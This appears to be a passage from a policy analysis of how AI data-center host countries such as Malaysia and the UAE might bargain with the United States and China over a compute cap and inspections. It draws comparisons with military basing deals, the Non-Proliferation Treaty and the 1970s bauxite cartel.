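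Other hosts overestimated how much the United States needed them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Turkey asked for more than $6 billion to let American troops attack from its territory. Its parliament voted against the plan, and the United States invaded from Kuwait. In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have paid $203 million a year for the naval base at Subic Bay. American forces left the next year and moved some of the work to Singapore, another member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

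The political scientist Alexander Cooley adds in *Base Politics*, published in Foreign Affairs, that a host's type of government affects how long a bargain lasts. He reviews American basing deals with authoritarian rulers in Spain, Portugal and the Philippines. Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, accepted American bases in 1953, but an elected government made Washington withdraw 72 fighter jets in 1988. Malaysian voters could similarly elect a government that wanted to reopen the terms of the cap. A Gulf monarchy can promise continuity more easily, as long as the ruling family stays in power.

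### Do companies lose power once they have built?

The economist Raymond Vernon described a pattern in foreign investment called the obsolescing bargain. A country that wants a copper mine offers low taxes, because the company could still go elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it, and the government raises the taxes. By this reasoning, Malaysia's bargaining position should strengthen steadily as companies build data centers in Johor.

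The theory fits the buildings, power lines and cooling systems, which stay where they are, but it fits the chips badly because a company can remove them and they lose value quickly. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents of evenly mixed ages, and each chip is worth running for five years. If deliveries stopped, the site would lose 20,000 a year and have 60,000 left after two years. A government that seized the site or taxed it heavily would gain for a while but would have to negotiate with an American supplier again for the next delivery.

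In the Gulf, Vernon's argument partly works in reverse. When G42 or Humain pays for a campus, the host is spending its own money, and the foreign supplier can tighten its conditions afterward. Washington can do so when G42's special status expires in April 2027, after Abu Dhabi has spent heavily. Malaysia has less public money at risk in the chips, though its power company has built connections for tenants that may never come.

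Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's 2019 theory of weaponized interdependence, as Yang and Li summarize it, holds that a government with legal power over a central point in a network can watch what passes through and deny others access. Washington has that power over advanced chips because nearly everyone who wants them depends on American designers. Johor is a hub in a narrower sense, since it holds most of the offshore compute that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants. Malaysia could therefore greatly inconvenience Chinese developers but could do little to Nvidia.

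Yang and Li object that this theory gives too little weight to the leverage countries outside the center get from their markets and regulations. But the bargains they describe, in which cloud companies invest locally to gain market access, work only when the company wants the country's customers. A developer that rents chips in Johor to serve users in China doesn't need Malaysian customers, so Malaysia has less to withhold from it.

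### What hosts could ask for

The items in the table would cost the two powers very different amounts, and some would be much easier to take back.

| Request | Cost to the powers | How they could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Compute allowance | Less room for themselves, if the world total is fixed | By changing the treaty, or refusing chip licenses |
| Access to frontier models | Little money, some security risk | By closing the accounts, within a day |
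| Seat in the inspection body | Some secrecy and control | By changing the treaty |
| Yearly compensation | About $1 billion for Malaysia, if it matched CIMB's worst case | By leaving it out of the next budget |
| Advanced weapons | Risk that the rival power learns their secrets | By withholding spare parts and later deliveries |
| Lower tariffs | Lost revenue and complaints from domestic producers | By raising them again, within weeks |

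Paying a country a billion dollars a year for its cooperation would not be unusual. The United States has given Egypt $1.3 billion in military aid in most years since the late 1980s, largely to support Egypt's peace with Israel. But money alone would not interest the UAE, which is already rich, or satisfy India's wish to train its own models.

A seat on the inspection body may be the best deal for both sides. The United States and China would give up little computing power, and the host's own inspectors could check whether the two powers treated its data centers fairly. But those inspectors would also learn what American and Chinese developers were doing. Under the Scher draft, the Executive Council could later remove the seat by amendment, so a host would want a veto over changes to its own terms.

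Hosts should be wary of promises about future conduct. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear weapons on its territory to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. The fuel arrived, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

### The nuclear bargain as a model

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also exchanges restraint for technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires countries with the technology to help develop it. All members promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Neither article sets a quantity or a deadline, so no country could easily prove that it had received too little.

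The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. When its members extended it forever in 1995, the countries without nuclear weapons lost the ability to threaten to let it expire. Arab countries obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but no such zone exists. A host negotiating a compute cap would do better to seek fixed amounts and a renewal date, much as Washington put an expiry date on G42's access to chips.

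The UAE has already made a stricter nuclear bargain on better terms. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two main routes to a bomb. In return, it received access to American nuclear technology and a promise that no other country in the Middle East would get a more generous deal. A South Korean company then built four reactors at Barakah, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

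In a similar exchange for AI, a host would give up large training runs, as the UAE gave up enrichment, and run advanced models trained abroad, as the UAE runs its reactors on imported fuel. The host would need a guaranteed supply of models, preferably from more than one country, since an American company could cut off access overnight. A promise that no other host would get better terms would also be valuable, particularly to Saudi Arabia, which has seen the UAE get privileges first.

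The comparison with nuclear power is weaker when it comes to inspections. Uranium fuel for a power reactor needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, so a country that imports its fuel and has no enrichment plant can't easily cheat. But a computing cluster sold for inference can be switched to training within hours. The United States and China would therefore demand more intrusive checks than the UAE accepts at its Barakah nuclear plant, and the host could reasonably ask for more in return.

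### Acting together

Hosts could ask for more if they negotiated as a group. In *Small States, Great Power?*, Long calls this collective power and distinguishes it from the power a small country gets from its own assets or by influencing a larger country. Kuik (2022) uses the term "group hedging" for how Southeast Asian countries deal with the United States and China through regional institutions.

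ASEAN would be the obvious forum, but it is loosely organized. In *Binary Trap Threatens ASEAN's Hedging Role*, Kuik describes its members' efforts as converging without necessarily being coordinated. He warns that the group will weaken if members put their great-power patrons ahead of one another. ASEAN decides by consensus, and its members include both the Philippines, which is an American treaty ally, and Cambodia, which is close to China. Its members agreed in 1995 to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. They also asked the five recognized nuclear powers to sign a protocol respecting the ban, but none had signed by 2024.

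Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia might do better bargaining as a group. The November shipping rule covers all of them, so they share a complaint, and together they have most of the region's Chinese-linked data centers. Adding the Gulf states and India would bring in more compute but also more disagreement, because the UAE already has privileges that it would not want to share and India would want allowances that took account of population.

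The powers could also break up a group by favoring whoever signed first. Suppose they set aside an allowance of 1 million H100-equivalents for five hosts:

Equal shares: 1,000,000 ÷ 5 = 200,000 each

First three to sign get 300,000 each: 100,000 left, or 50,000 each for the other two

If the five hosts stayed together and won a quarter more, each would get 250,000. That is less than the 300,000 for signing early but far more than the 50,000 for signing late, so each host would have good reason to leave the group and sign before the others did.

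Bauxite producers had this problem in the 1970s. In 1974 Jamaica and other countries that mined bauxite, the ore of aluminum, formed an association modeled on the oil exporters' cartel. Jamaica then put a heavy levy on its mining companies, and its revenue rose several times over. Australia, a fellow member, did not match the levy. The companies put much of their new investment in Australia, Guinea and Brazil, and Jamaica's output fell, though a recession was partly to blame.

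Hosts could cooperate more easily on things they don't have to divide. If all of them required operators to name their customers, none would lose tenants to a neighbor without that rule. They could also demand a shared seat in the inspection body and take turns filling it. Agreeing on how to split money and chip allowances would be much harder, because every host would want a larger share.

### Pivotal states or replaceable landlords?

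Seer and Tseng argue that Malaysia's choices about AI infrastructure will decide whether American export controls work, and they want Washington to offer it a partnership. They write for a think tank funded by Taiwan's government, which has its own interest in keeping advanced chips from China. Since their article appeared, Washington has acted without Malaysia's consent to restrict the rental of computing power to Chinese companies. It evidently needed Malaysia less than they thought to write the rules, though it may still need Malaysia's help to detect violations.

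Simón and Figiaconi argue more generally that great powers treat valuable hedgers gently. If a country could tip the balance in a war, each power would rather leave it uncommitted than risk pushing it toward the other. They cite how Britain and Germany treated the Netherlands before the First World War, and how the United States and China treat Singapore today. Germany changed its war plan to avoid Dutch territory, partly so it could keep trading through a neutral country. But it invaded neutral Belgium because its army wanted the route to France, so a country's value can also give a great power a reason to invade. It is also doubtful that any host's data centers could tip the balance in a war, and Singapore's value comes largely from its position on a major shipping route.

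By contrast, the economist Danny Quah expects no country to keep an advantage in hosting. If he is right, tenants can always find another host country. Part of Southeast Asia's appeal, besides land and power, has been its professed neutrality, which let American technology meet Chinese demand, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*. That advantage shrinks when Washington restricts Chinese tenants, and a joint cap would shrink it further.

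Quah is probably right that Malaysia has little bargaining power over its tenants. Given a year or two, a developer could find a replacement for Johor, so Malaysia could not charge much more than its competitors for long. But Washington and Beijing could not ignore Malaysia as easily, because developers' ability to move strengthens a host's position with the two powers. If developers can move anywhere, the powers need every suitable country to enforce the cap, since one that refuses could take in the training that the others turned away.

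How much a host gains by threatening to withhold consent to inspections depends on the limit and on how many chips it already has. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a large cluster could break the cap long before a halt in chip deliveries had any effect, so the United States and China might offer a lot for the host's quick consent. The same cluster would need months to reach 10^27 FLOP, which would give Washington time to apply pressure. Saudi Arabia has few chips running, so its threat would not be credible under either limit. Malaysia and the UAE could make a credible threat under the 10^24 limit, provided they bargained before they signed.
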